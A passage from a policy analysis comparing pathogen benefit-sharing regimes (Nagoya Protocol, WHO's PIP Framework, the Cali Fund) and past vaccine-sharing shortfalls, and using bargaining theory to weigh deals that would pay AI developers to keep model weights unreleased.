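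These figures exclude scientists who avoid the rules. The Canadian team that built horsepox from a published sequence, apparently to avoid a supplier's terms, got the virus without signing a benefit-sharing contract. The figures would also exclude a research group that switched to a species from a country with no access law.

### What the PIP Framework has collected and secured

WHO runs the PIP Framework and also keeps the record of its results. According to WHO, the $350 million from manufacturers has supported 86 countries. Companies and institutions have signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts, which as of December 2025 had secured:

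- about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production
- up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment
- 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Companies have paid fairly reliably, although the framework has no penalty for those that don't. If the target was $28 million in each of the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, WHO asked for $392 million in total and has collected about nine-tenths of it.

That is about $25 million a year, roughly four times what governments report under the Nagoya Protocol. The money also reaches more countries. If it were divided equally among the 86, each would get a little under $300,000 a year, about the same as the Nagoya average for the 22 countries that received anything. The actual average is lower because WHO also uses the contribution to run the framework's secretariat and pay for the response to a future pandemic.

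WHO spends the preparedness money mainly where surveillance and laboratories are weak, whether or not those countries have supplied a valuable virus. This is sensible for public health, but it means the framework doesn't pay for samples as a Nagoya contract might. A government that wanted a return on its own viruses could reasonably feel it had received an aid programme instead.

WHO publishes the programme's milestones every six months and its indicators every year. These are useful for checking that the money was spent on what WHO had planned, but they are weaker evidence that countries are better prepared, since WHO is assessing its own programme. Statements from recipients offer some support, though WHO chose which recipients to quote. For example, the head of Egypt's drug authority credits the framework with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach WHO's third maturity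 level for regulating both vaccines and medicines.

The product commitments are harder to value because they are shares of future production. If manufacturers produced a billion doses of pandemic vaccine in the first year, 11% would give WHO 110 million, enough for 55 million people at two doses each. The 11% includes both doses that companies would donate and doses that WHO would have to buy. The other quantities are small for a worldwide emergency. Five million antiviral courses would be about one for every 1,600 people alive, and the diagnostic kits would be about 2,900 for each of the 86 countries.

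No pandemic has tested any of these contracts. The 2009 deliveries came before the framework, and COVID-19 fell outside the framework, which covers only influenza. WHO has received and spent the payments, but the vaccine share depends on what companies and their governments do when supplies are short.

### The Cali Fund's $7,085

The biodiversity convention's members designed the Cali Fund to solve some of the problems with bilateral contracts. A company would make one payment a year without having to trace each sequence to its country of origin. CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the decision that created the fund, suggests a rate of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. At least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities.

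The decision asks for payment from companies that use sequence data, directly or indirectly, and that exceed two of three size thresholds:

- $20 million in assets
- $50 million in annual sales
- $5 million in annual profit.

It lists the sectors most likely to qualify, including pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, and biotechnology. Universities and public databases don't have to pay.

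The list also includes artificial intelligence, as a technical service related to sequence data. A large company that trained a model on genomes to design new proteins would be expected to contribute. It is less clear whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would be, if the chatbot's training data happened to include some published sequences. That depends on what counts as "indirect" use, which governments haven't settled.

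The payments are voluntary, and the decision only invites governments to give companies a reason to contribute. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund opened in February 2025 and that its designers had said it might raise a billion dollars a year. By 20 October 2026, Prozomix had paid $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000, and two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571. No other company had paid. At the suggested rates, a drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay at least $10 million a year, more than a thousand times what the fund had received in total.

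Companies have an obvious reason to wait, since they can already download the sequences. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. No country has passed a law that rewards contributors, according to Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet.

Companies also worry about paying twice. A contributor to the Cali Fund receives a certificate stating that it has shared its benefits for the year, but national authorities may not accept it. The concern is reasonable, since Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that 14 of the 22 countries that reported income have laws covering sequence data as well as physical material, among them India, Brazil, Costa Rica and South Africa. A company could pay the fund and still receive a demand for payment from the country that has earned the most under the Nagoya Protocol.

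The industry has objections besides double payment. The international drug makers' federation, IFPMA, told AFP that the fund overlaps with existing law and reflects a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) describes documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Better certificates might therefore bring in some companies without winning over the industry as a whole.

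Governments had a chance to strengthen the fund at the convention's conference in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026. Under the 2024 decision, they were supposed to set the size thresholds and payment rates there and agree on a formula for distributing the money. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts. The conference president's draft on this subject, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, mostly postponed the decisions. The wording may have changed before adoption, but under the draft governments would:

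- reaffirm the suggested rates without making them final
- let the fund issue annual certificates for a transitional period, while a committee works on their legal effect
- set up a working group to report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028
- adopt the formula for distributing money at that conference.

The draft would allow earlier payouts only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. It would also ask governments and companies for their views on charging for particular products and services, which might be easier to defend than charging a percentage of a company's total revenue. None of these steps would require anyone to pay before 2028.

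A study for the convention, cited by Van Vooren and Gevrenova, estimated that the system could raise from $5 million to $1 billion a year. Reaching the upper end would require clear rules on who pays and an assurance that payment ends any obligation under national laws. So far, even the lower end looks optimistic, but donors at Yerevan announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding through other channels, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

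### Why the influenza framework raised more

| | Nagoya Protocol | PIP Framework | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money received | About $53–54 million | About $350 million | $7,085 |
| Approximate amount per year | $6 million | $25 million | $4,000 |
| Who pays | Users, under separate contracts | Manufacturers that use WHO's influenza network | Companies that volunteer |
| Products secured for emergencies | No common total | About 11% of future pandemic vaccine, plus antivirals and test kits | None |

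The PIP Framework deals with a small, identifiable industry, so WHO can work out what each company should pay. Users of genetic resources under the Nagoya Protocol range from perfume makers to university botanists, and a provider country may not know some of them exist.

Standard contracts with a single institution also save much negotiation. If 100 companies each wanted material from 65 countries with access laws, they could need 6,500 separate contracts, compared with 100 under a common pool. Real companies use material from far fewer countries, but the parties to each Nagoya contract still have to negotiate payments and patents, often before anyone knows whether the material is worth anything. An SMTA2 leaves some terms open, but the company starts from a short list of options and negotiates only with WHO.

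Manufacturers also need WHO's network repeatedly, because influenza viruses keep changing. A manufacturer that relies on the network's vaccine strains every year has a reason to stay on good terms with WHO, even without a penalty for missing a payment. By contrast, a company that has bought one plant extract may never need the provider country again.

The Cali Fund is a useful test of this explanation because it also has a common pool and a standard rate, yet it has raised almost nothing. Its potential contributors are spread over many industries, and they get the sequence data whether they pay or not. Pooling makes payment simpler but doesn't give companies a reason to pay. The PIP Framework has had all its other advantages from the start, so it is hard to say which of them mattered most.

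Based on this record, AI access would probably be better delivered through a few standard contracts than through case-by-case negotiation. If five companies supplied advanced models to 60 countries, separate deals could require 300 negotiations, and the poorest countries would probably get the worst terms. A common institution could instead sign one contract with each company and distribute the access itself. The companies would have to need something from the institution or be legally required to sign. Otherwise, they would have as little reason to contribute as the companies that have ignored the Cali Fund.

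## Whether promised vaccines arrived in past emergencies

In the 2009 influenza pandemic, governments and companies pledged about 200 million doses of vaccine for poorer countries, and WHO delivered 78 million. In 2021 COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned. In both cases, many of the doses arrived after rich countries had supplied their own people.

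Neither emergency fell under the PIP Framework, so both are evidence of what happens to promises made without its contracts, and of which obstacles such contracts might have removed.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Countries shared the new H1N1 virus quickly. Its gene sequence was public by 27 April 2009, manufacturers had samples by 8 May, and no country demanded vaccines in return. But many rich countries already had advance purchase agreements, under which a manufacturer reserves doses for a country or fills its order first once WHO declares a pandemic. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) recounts that developed countries bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could make. According to PBS (2009), 85 of WHO's 193 members said in September that they had no access to the vaccine, while the United States had ordered 195 million doses.

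WHO asked for donations of H1N1 vaccine and hoped to cover about 10% of the population of 95 developing countries, or roughly 200 million people (CIDRAP News, *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine*, 2009). The figures below come from WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010) and Halabi's *Obstacles to pH1N1 Vaccine Availability* (2015).

| Stage | Doses |
|---|---|
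| Pledged | About 200 million |
| Committed in signed agreements | 122.5 million |
| Delivered by 1 August 2010 | 60.5 million, to 65 countries |
| Delivered by the end of the programme in September 2010 | 78 million, to 77 countries |

The first shipments left in January 2010, about three months after Americans began receiving the vaccine. Kenya got 730,000 doses on 24 March, South Africa 3.5 million on 12 May and Zimbabwe 1.25 million on 20 July. WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August, with another 15 million doses scheduled for delivery that month. Countries in WHO's African region waited an average of 261 days after expressing interest.

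Much of the delay came from negotiating contracts during the pandemic. Sanofi announced a donation of up to 100 million doses in June 2009 but did not sign an agreement until December. GSK signed in November and eventually gave just over 24 million doses. The United States signed in December, Britain in May 2010 and Singapore in June. Manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over side effects. In more than half of the recipient countries, the national regulator required more than WHO's approval of a vaccine.

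When WHO asked manufacturers to reserve 10% of production for UN agencies to buy, many cited existing agreements with rich countries as an obstacle, according to Halabi. A company can now choose to reserve the same share under an SMTA2.

Governments put their own people first as well. On 17 September 2009 the United States pledged to donate 10% of its vaccine purchases. Six weeks later, with production behind schedule, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that at-risk Americans had to come before donations (AFP, *Americans first before US donates H1N1 flu vaccine*, 2009). Australia told its manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, so even a rich country with a contract could not be sure of getting doses made abroad. Canada chose a domestic supplier because it feared that other countries would block exports.

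Fidler points out that developed countries agreed to donate only after learning that a single dose protected adults, which doubled the supply, and that the virus was mild. The donors therefore gave up little. The mildness may also explain part of the shortfall, since some countries had less reason to hurry and others were slow to prepare plans for using the vaccine.

Fidler expected a more severe virus to make rich countries guard their supplies more closely, and saw little prospect of a global framework. WHO's members adopted the PIP Framework a year later, so he was too pessimistic about a framework, but it left governments the freedom of action he thought they would defend. COVID-19 later tested his prediction about supplies.

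### COVID-19 and COVAX

In April 2020, WHO and UNICEF launched COVAX with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. COVAX was to buy vaccines in bulk for its participants, with donors paying for 92 poorer countries. The plan for 2021 was 2 billion doses, enough for about 20% of the population of each participating country.

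COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses by 30 December 2021, a third of them that month, according to Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). Itad, a consultancy that evaluated the programme's first two years, puts the year's total at almost 1 billion, of which 833 million went to low- and middle-income countries, against a target of 950 million for those countries. Most of the overall shortfall was therefore in doses meant for richer participants, many of which had bought directly from manufacturers. The delay was a bigger problem for poorer countries than the number of doses they had received by the end of the year.

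COVAX started quickly. Gavi calculates that the first doses reached people in lower-income countries 39 days after the rollout began in high-income ones. But COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped the company's exports in spring 2021 during a severe outbreak at home. Deliveries slowed sharply until August.

Italy also restricted exports, and in March 2021 it blocked a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia, a rich country that had paid for them. Inter Press Service reported that José Manuel Durão Barroso, Gavi's chair, blamed the shortfall on the situation in India, export restrictions, hoarding by richer countries and manufacturers' failure to prioritise fair access. Barroso was defending a programme that Gavi helped to run, but the independent evaluations describe many of the same problems.

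COVAX also ordered late. It eventually raised more than $12 billion, but it had far less in mid-2020, when rich countries were placing their first orders. Moderna agreed to sell the United States 100 million doses in August 2020. It signed a contract with Gavi nine months later for up to 500 million doses, but only 34 million were due in 2021, so Moderna could supply the United States first without breaching either contract.

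RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) compared COVAX's results with its goals. The evaluators interviewed more than 60 people, reviewed nearly 200 documents, surveyed 133 people in 62 countries and studied six countries in detail. They concluded that dependence on a single source was the main limit on supply before 2022. The four organisations that ran COVAX commissioned the evaluation, and many interviewees had been involved in COVAX. The method is suited to explaining how decisions led to shortages, but there was no comparison group, so it can't establish how poorer countries would have fared without COVAX.

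The shortage became a surplus in 2022, partly because COVAX accepted large quantities of donated doses. It then had to renegotiate its own purchases to limit waste. At the start of that year, 34 countries had vaccinated less than 10% of their people, and they needed help delivering vaccines more than they needed additional doses. By the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries, according to Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026). It had planned to deliver about that many by the end of 2021.

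COVAX nevertheless saved many lives. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths* describes a modelling study that used excess mortality in 185 countries and territories to estimate how many more people would have died without vaccines. By the end of 2021, COVAX had supplied a quarter of the doses in the 92 poorer countries and averted an estimated 857,000 deaths, or 13% of those that vaccination prevented there. Its share of deaths averted would be lower than its share of doses if its doses tended to arrive later than others.

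The figure of 2.7 million deaths averted probably overstates what COVAX added, because it assumes that nobody would otherwise have received the vaccines. Without COVAX, some countries would have bought doses elsewhere and some donors would have given theirs directly. Even if only a quarter of the deaths averted were due to COVAX's existence, that would be about 675,000 lives, which would make the programme worth having even though it badly missed its targets.

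### Mpox and the Bundibugyo virus

Vaccine should have been easier to supply for mpox, because one already existed. Rich countries had used it in their 2022 outbreaks and kept stocks. When WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August 2024, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had most of the cases and no vaccination campaign. The first 99,100 doses, donated by the European Union, arrived on 5 September.

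Three weeks was fast compared with 2009, but the country had already been reporting thousands of cases a year when the emergency was declared. Gavi agreed that September to buy up to 500,000 doses, and in November WHO and its partners allocated 899,000 doses to nine African countries. The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, had estimated that the continent needed 10 million doses. The emergency lasted until September 2025.

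Gavi set up its First Response Fund so that it could buy vaccines without first raising the money. The United States, Japan and four European countries supported the fund, which outlasted the mpox outbreak.

The fund was used again after the DRC confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, on 15 May 2026. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* that by late November more than 12,000 people had caught it and over 5,900 had died.

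The United States had a stockpile of MBP134, an experimental antibody drug, and at first reserved it for Americans at high risk after exposure. On 16 June advocacy groups urged the government to share the drug (Reuters, *Advocacy groups urge US to share experimental Ebola drug for outbreak trials*, 2026). A week later it agreed to supply doses for a trial and for compassionate use, meaning treatment outside a trial, but would not disclose how many (Sunny, Mahatole and Rigby, *US provides Ebola treatment for outbreak in Congo, bringing trials closer*, 2026). The trial results could help the drug win American approval. The US also gave Uganda doses, but only in August, after Uganda had brought its own outbreak of 20 confirmed cases under control (allAfrica, *US Gives Uganda Experimental Ebola Treatment As DRC Outbreak Continues to Spread*, 2026).

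An existing vaccine stockpile worked much faster. Since 2021, WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) have jointly managed a reserve of Ervebo, a vaccine against the most common type of Ebola, with money from Gavi. allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines* (2026) reports that the DRC asked for doses in mid-August 2026 and had approval for 70,000 about a week later. The doses were already made and paid for, and none of the organizations managing them had a population of its own to put first.

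The doses were released quickly but not widely used, because nobody knew whether Ervebo protected people against Bundibugyo virus. Of the 70,000 doses, 20,000 were for a trial and the rest for health and other frontline workers. *Waiting Is Not an Option*, from MSF's research arm Epicentre, reports MSF's complaint in November that research rules still kept the vaccine from most people at risk. WHO wanted better evidence before wider use. A benefit-sharing contract wouldn't have settled this dispute over how to use a scarce and unproven vaccine.

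A vaccine designed for the virus may follow. In November Gavi signed an advance purchase agreement for up to 1.5 million doses of a candidate from Oxford University and the Serum Institute, if it succeeds in trials and is approved. The company has already made the active ingredient for more than half a million doses. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) describes plans to deal with regulation and legal liability while the trials are running. Both delayed vaccines for months in 2009.

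Practice has therefore improved on the problems that money and planning can fix. The evidence of improvement on export bans is much weaker. Gavi is again relying on the Serum Institute, but India has no Ebola outbreak and little reason to keep the vaccine. Neither mpox nor Bundibugyo virus forced rich countries to choose between vaccinating most of their own people and keeping a promise to others.

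### What a PIP-style contract would have fixed

| Cause of the shortfall | Example | Would a PIP-style contract fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| No binding contract | 200 million doses pledged in 2009, 122.5 million committed | Largely |
| No money at the start | COVAX ordering after rich countries | For donated doses, but not for those WHO has to buy |
| Export bans | India in 2021 | No |
| Limited production | COVAX's dependence on one supplier | No, though licences might help over several years |
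| Donors serving themselves first | The American delay in October 2009 | For companies' doses, but not for governments' donations |

A contract signed in advance would have helped most in 2009, when companies and WHO spent the first six months agreeing on terms. Such a contract can also change the order in which a company serves its customers. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses a month and has sold 500 million to rich countries, which are entitled to be supplied first. If WHO has to wait until those orders are filled, it gets nothing for five months. If it has a right to 10% of doses as they are made, it gets 50 million in those five months, and the rich countries wait about 17 days longer for their last dose.

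WHO can receive its share only if the manufacturer's other contracts leave room for it. Halabi warns that commitments under the PIP Framework have to coexist with advance purchase agreements, which more governments signed after 2009. A company that has promised the same doses to WHO and to a government will have to break one of the promises, and a rich government that regulates the company and buys from it every year has more ways to punish it than WHO does.

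Donated doses spare countries the purchase price but not the cost of using them. In 2010 WHO had enough money to ship all the vaccine that donors had pledged, but most low-income countries had large gaps in their budgets for distributing it. WHO's 10% share also depends on output, so if a factory produces a tenth of what it planned, WHO gets a tenth of the doses it expected.

An export ban can block delivery even under a well-written contract. In 2021 COVAX had a supplier, an order and money to pay, but its doses could not leave India. Spreading production across several countries would reduce the risk, because one ban would stop only part of the supply.

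### Whether AI access would become scarce in the same way

The vaccine record suggests that promises to share a good are least reliable when it is scarcest. Donors gave most freely once they had secured their own supplies, and the US initially reserved MBP134 for Americans before releasing it abroad.

AI models seem at first to avoid this problem. A vaccine maker has to produce every dose, but an AI developer can serve another country with a model it has already trained, and an extra copy of the weights costs almost nothing. So a promise of access to an older or smaller model should be fairly easy to keep.

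Running a model still takes computing capacity, which can be short when demand peaks. Suppose a provider can handle 100 million requests an hour and has reserved 10 million of them for beneficiary countries. The promise costs the provider no sales if paying customers want 70 million requests, but if they want 120 million, every reserved request displaces a paying one. At one cent per request, keeping the promise would then cost the provider $100,000 an hour in lost revenue and put it under pressure to slow the reserved service.

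Ordinary peaks in AI demand are less serious than a vaccine shortage because they may last only hours, they come at different times in different parts of the world, and some work can wait until night. An emergency that raised demand everywhere at once would be more like a pandemic. In a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, every government would want the best available model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. The government of the provider's home country would probably want the country's hospitals and banks served first.

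Access to the strongest models can also be scarce because a government decides they are too dangerous to offer abroad, and more servers would not help. Such a decision would work like an export ban, and it is most likely to affect the models that beneficiaries would most want.

The Ebola stockpile suggests a partial remedy. An international institution could pay in advance for servers outside the provider's country and run a recent model on them, so that a surge in demand or a change of policy at home would not cut off the service. But each additional site holding the weights is another place where someone could steal them, and a theft could lead to the open release that an access-for-restraint deal is meant to prevent. Such a reserve would make sense for models whose theft would do limited harm. For the strongest models, beneficiaries would still depend on the provider and its government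 to keep the service running in an emergency.

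## What bargaining theory predicts

A developer that doubts a promised benefit will arrive has to discount the promise before deciding whether to join a deal. Bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from an agreement, offers a simple way to calculate that discount. It also suggests why some sellers can demand a lot in return and others almost nothing, and why deals can be delayed or collapse even when they would help both sides.

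### When a holdout accepts

A holdout should accept if the chance of delivery times the value of the benefit, less the cost of complying, exceeds its outside option:

p × B − C > O

Suppose a developer expects to gain $50 million by publishing a strong model's weights, through publicity and paid services built around the model. A group of governments offers the developer AI access worth $100 million if it keeps the weights private. Keeping them private would cost the developer $20 million in security and inspections.

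- If the chance of delivery is 0.9, the deal is worth 0.9 × 100 − 20 = $70 million, and the developer accepts.
- If the chance is 0.5, the deal is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 million, and the developer refuses.

The break-even chance of delivery is 0.7, so governments with a poor record of keeping promises have to offer more. An offer of about $78 million would be enough at a 0.9 chance of delivery, but at 0.5 the offer would have to be $140 million.

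Decisions in the pathogen record are consistent with this formula. Most companies ignored the Cali Fund, which offered them little that they couldn't already download. Several African governments accepted vague American promises when refusing could have cost them health funding. But this is weak evidence for the formula, because someone who knows the outcome can choose values for its four unknowns that explain almost any decision. The formula is more useful for showing what would have to change to turn a refusal into an acceptance.

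The outside option also depends on what others do. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti 1996) models sales that harm bystanders even if they refuse to take part. In the AI case, a developer may find refusal more attractive when others show restraint. If every other developer holds back, the only open model might attract all the users who want one, raising the value of release from $50 million to $80 million. The developer would then refuse even at a 0.9 chance of delivery, so the last holdout could be the hardest to persuade.

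If a deal needs five holdouts and each independently accepts with probability 0.9, all five accept with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. To raise the overall probability to 0.9, each would have to accept with probability of about 0.98. Real decisions wouldn't be independent. If all five judged the governments' reliability the same way, they might nearly always accept or refuse together, and the overall probability would be closer to 0.9.

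### Why one more sample is often worth little

A seller has leverage only if the buyer would lose something when that particular seller walks away. *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) applied this idea to wild species. Conservationists had hoped that drug companies would pay to protect forests that might contain new medicines, but the paper calculated that one additional species was worth at most a modest amount to the companies, even under favourable assumptions.

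*Biodiversity Prospecting*, a summary for general readers from Resources for the Future, the American institute where Simpson worked, explains the reasoning. An extra species is worth the expected payoff from testing it, multiplied by the chance that no other species provides the product.

Suppose a cure is worth $100 million, each species has a 1% chance of containing it, and testing is free. If there were only one species, it would be worth $1 million. With 1,000 others available, the chance that none of them contains the cure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so one more species is worth about $43.

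An extra species is still worth little if the cure is rarer. If each species has only a one-in-a-million chance of providing the cure and there are a million others, there is a 37% chance that all the others fail, but the expected payoff from testing the extra species is only $100. Its value is therefore about $37, which is the highest value any probability gives with that many species. Wild species as a whole can therefore be extremely valuable to medicine even when one more is worth almost nothing.

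The institute's researchers estimated that drug companies would pay only a couple of dollars per hectare to preserve some of the most threatened and species-rich habitats. They concluded that the incentive to conserve would be negligible even if landowners had a legal right to all the proceeds. This may partly explain why the Nagoya Protocol has raised so little money, although weak enforcement would have a similar effect.

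The argument is weaker when a buyer knows which sample it needs. A laboratory facing an outbreak needs the virus that is making people ill, and other viruses are no substitute. A provider country's leverage then depends on how many other places can supply that virus, and after the first weeks of an outbreak many usually can. Most provider countries therefore have strong leverage only briefly, if at all. Indonesia's leverage lasted unusually long because laboratories kept needing its newest strains.

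### Enforcing benefits at the point of sale

Love uses the same reasoning to argue for tying benefits to product sales instead of access to the virus. A manufacturer won't promise a share of its production in return for a virus it can get elsewhere.

Love thinks AI also makes it harder to trace which viruses a company has used. Drug developers train models on millions of sequences from many countries, and training blends what the models learn from each sequence. When such a model suggests a new drug, nobody can show that one country's sequence led to it. Countries would then find it almost impossible to claim a benefit that depends on proving use.

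Love's organisation, Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), has drafted the proposal as a 160-word annex. According to KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations* (2026), the requirement to show a supply contract with WHO before selling a pandemic product would apply only to products used against the pathogen in question. Love argues that a company can't easily replace a large national market.

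This is true when the company has doses to spare, but much less so in a shortage. Suppose it makes 100 million doses a month at a cost of $4 each and can sell them for $20. A contract with WHO requires it to donate 10 million and sell another 10 million at $10, so it gives up $300 million a month. If countries without the rule would buy all 100 million doses at the full price, the company loses nothing by refusing to sign. If they would buy only 70 million, refusing costs it $480 million in lost profit, so it signs. Signing is more profitable only if refusing would leave more than about 19 million doses unsold, so the rule would give the company less reason to sign in a shortage.

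Love concedes that governments could ignore the rule, just as some put national interests first during COVID-19, but says the same is true of any system. Love reports that some of the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce the rule or don't believe others would.

Many developing countries want to keep access and benefits linked, as their delegates told the July meeting (Ramakrishnan and Rodrigues, 2026, *WHO: Developing countries insist PABS must uphold Article 12 and ABS principles*). Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, rejected any approach that "delinks access from benefit sharing". It wanted users to be bound when they get the material, so that benefits wouldn't depend on their generosity afterwards. Algeria made the same demand on behalf of the African region and four other countries. Namibia added that its sovereign rights over biological resources had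 to be stated in the text.

Indonesia also argued that the system should help developing countries build factories and technical capacity, and that it was never meant to be only about access to medical products. A rule that applies when a company registers a pandemic vaccine wouldn't do much for a laboratory in Windhoek between pandemics.

The two approaches are compatible, since Love would allow separate contracts on access that cover annual payments or technology transfer. The harder disagreement is over whom provider countries should trust. Under KEI's rule, they would rely on regulators in the rich markets, whose governments bought up the early COVID-19 vaccines. Under the linked system, they would rely on their own control of samples, which Simpson's argument suggests is often worth little. KEI's rule would probably secure more doses in a pandemic if the large markets adopted it, but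 provider countries have good reason to keep the link until then.

### Why durable agreements take longer

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation between states into two stages. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, then carry out the chosen deal while each is tempted to cheat.

Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because the threat of retaliation discourages cheating. Fearon agrees that expecting a long relationship helps in the second stage, enforcement, but argues that it makes the first stage, bargaining, harder. The longer an agreement will last, the more a state gains from better terms, and the more reason it has to hold out for them.

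In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Both would rather have either deal than none. The average wait is

T = D / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

D is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without an agreement. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a state values a benefit that comes a year later.

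In Fearon's example, D is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The average wait is one year. If the states care more about the future and r falls to 5%, the wait is two years, and at 2% it is five years. The wait is also five years if r stays at 10% but each state loses only 1 a year. These are the longest average waits the model allows, and in its other solutions one side gives in sooner.

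The PABS talks fit this pattern fairly well. The annex could govern pathogen sharing for decades, and delay does most countries little visible harm in a year without a pandemic. Health Policy Watch's *Powerful WHO Members Hint at Delay in Pandemic Talks* reports that several blocs said they would not compromise just to meet the May 2026 deadline. KEI (2026) counted 450 brackets marking disputed wording in the 17-page draft of 30 April. Pakistan warned against rushing to "manufacture a multilateral success" (Health Policy Watch, *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks*).

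Fearon found similar behaviour in trade talks. Deadlines that the negotiators set for themselves had little effect. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came just before the US government's legal authority to negotiate ran out. WHO's members set their own deadline for the annex and extended it when they missed it.

The American specimen agreements also fit this prediction, since governments signed them within months and for terms of five to ten years. But those countries also needed health aid urgently, which would explain the speed regardless of contract length. Fearon lists other ordinary causes of delay, including technical complexity and the time governments need to build support at home. The model also allows only two possible deals. When states can propose compromises between the two, they may settle at once, and it is unclear from theory how often they will.

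Fearon expects the risk of exclusion to speed up talks among many states, because the others may make a deal without a country that holds out too long. Colombia proposed something like this in July 2026, when it asked for the option of adopting the annex by vote. The EU opposed the idea, and Brazil asked whether the EU wanted a veto at WHO too. But as Fearon notes, the threat of exclusion doesn't work against a state that the agreement needs, and the annex needs Europe's vaccine makers.

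In an AI deal, every developer able to release a dangerous model might be essential in this way, so none of them would agree sooner for fear of being excluded. A short agreement covering only the current generation of models would give the parties less to fight over, so they could probably conclude it faster. But they would have to bargain again at each renewal, and a developer could publish its weights as soon as a term expired. A permanent limit would protect better but, if Fearon is right, would take longer to negotiate.

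The evidence is also biased, because states rarely bargain seriously over a deal they expect everyone to break. Fearon points out that studies of actual negotiations will therefore find many disputes over terms and few over enforcement, even if fear of cheating has prevented other talks from starting. The pathogen record has the same gap, so it can't show how many AI deals would never be negotiated because nobody could check whether a developer had kept its weights private.

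### Who is tempted to break the deal

A country that has handed over a virus can't take it back, and the recipient may then be tempted to stop providing the benefits it promised. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from the deal, but one of them can't credibly promise to keep its side later.

This is a large part of the case for signing contracts first. di Vito (2026) reports that in February, groups representing 85 countries pressed negotiators not to defer the essential rules on contracts and data until after the annex was adopted. The South Centre argues that the annex can't oblige states to share pathogens while leaving users free to decide whether to join.

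With model weights, the temptation is partly reversed. A developer that has kept its weights private can punish a payer that defaults by publishing them. If the developer takes the money and then publishes anyway, the payer can cancel future payments but can't recover the secrecy it paid for.

Suppose governments pay a developer $600 million to keep a model private for a year, after which the model will be outdated and harmless. Publishing it during that year would earn the developer $300 million.

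- If the governments pay everything in advance, the developer has nothing to lose by publishing the next day.
- If they pay $50 million at the end of each month, less than $300 million remains after the seventh payment, and publishing becomes the better choice.
- If they pay $20 million a month and hold back $360 million until the end of the year, the developer always has more to lose than to gain by publishing.

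Under the last schedule, the governments are the ones tempted to break the deal instead. By the end of the year they have already had the restraint they wanted, so they could refuse to pay the $360 million. To prevent this, they could deposit the money with a neutral institution, which would pay it out if the weights were still private. This works less well for AI access than for money, because nobody can deposit next year's best model in advance.

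A deal under which a developer stopped building models would create a different problem. After two years without training, the developer might be too far behind to threaten anyone, and the other party could cut off the developer's benefits without facing effective retaliation. Fearon explains that retaliation fails to protect an agreement when keeping the agreement weakens the party that would have to retaliate. Tingley, a political scientist, adds that caring more about the future can give a party that expects to grow weaker more reason to reject a peaceful bargain. A state would therefore be more likely to accept a limit on releases than an end to its own AI development, unless it received some lasting control over the systems it would come to depend on.

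The payer may also never start paying. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, studies goods that a buyer wants the owner to conserve, such as a tropical forest. While the owner conserves the forest, the buyer already has what it wants and would rather pay later. But the owner conserves only because it expects to be paid. Harstad shows that the outcome is uncertain, with the buyer sometimes delaying and the owner sometimes cutting down the trees.

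The same incentive applies to an unreleased model. Suppose releasing it would cost a government $10 billion, the developer wants $2 billion not to release it, and the government saves $8 million in interest for every month it delays payment. Waiting is cheaper if the government thinks the chance of a release in the next month is below about 0.1%. The government might therefore offer money to developers that seem likely to release their models but not to those known to be cautious.

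Harstad gives an example from the Solomon Islands, where villagers had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

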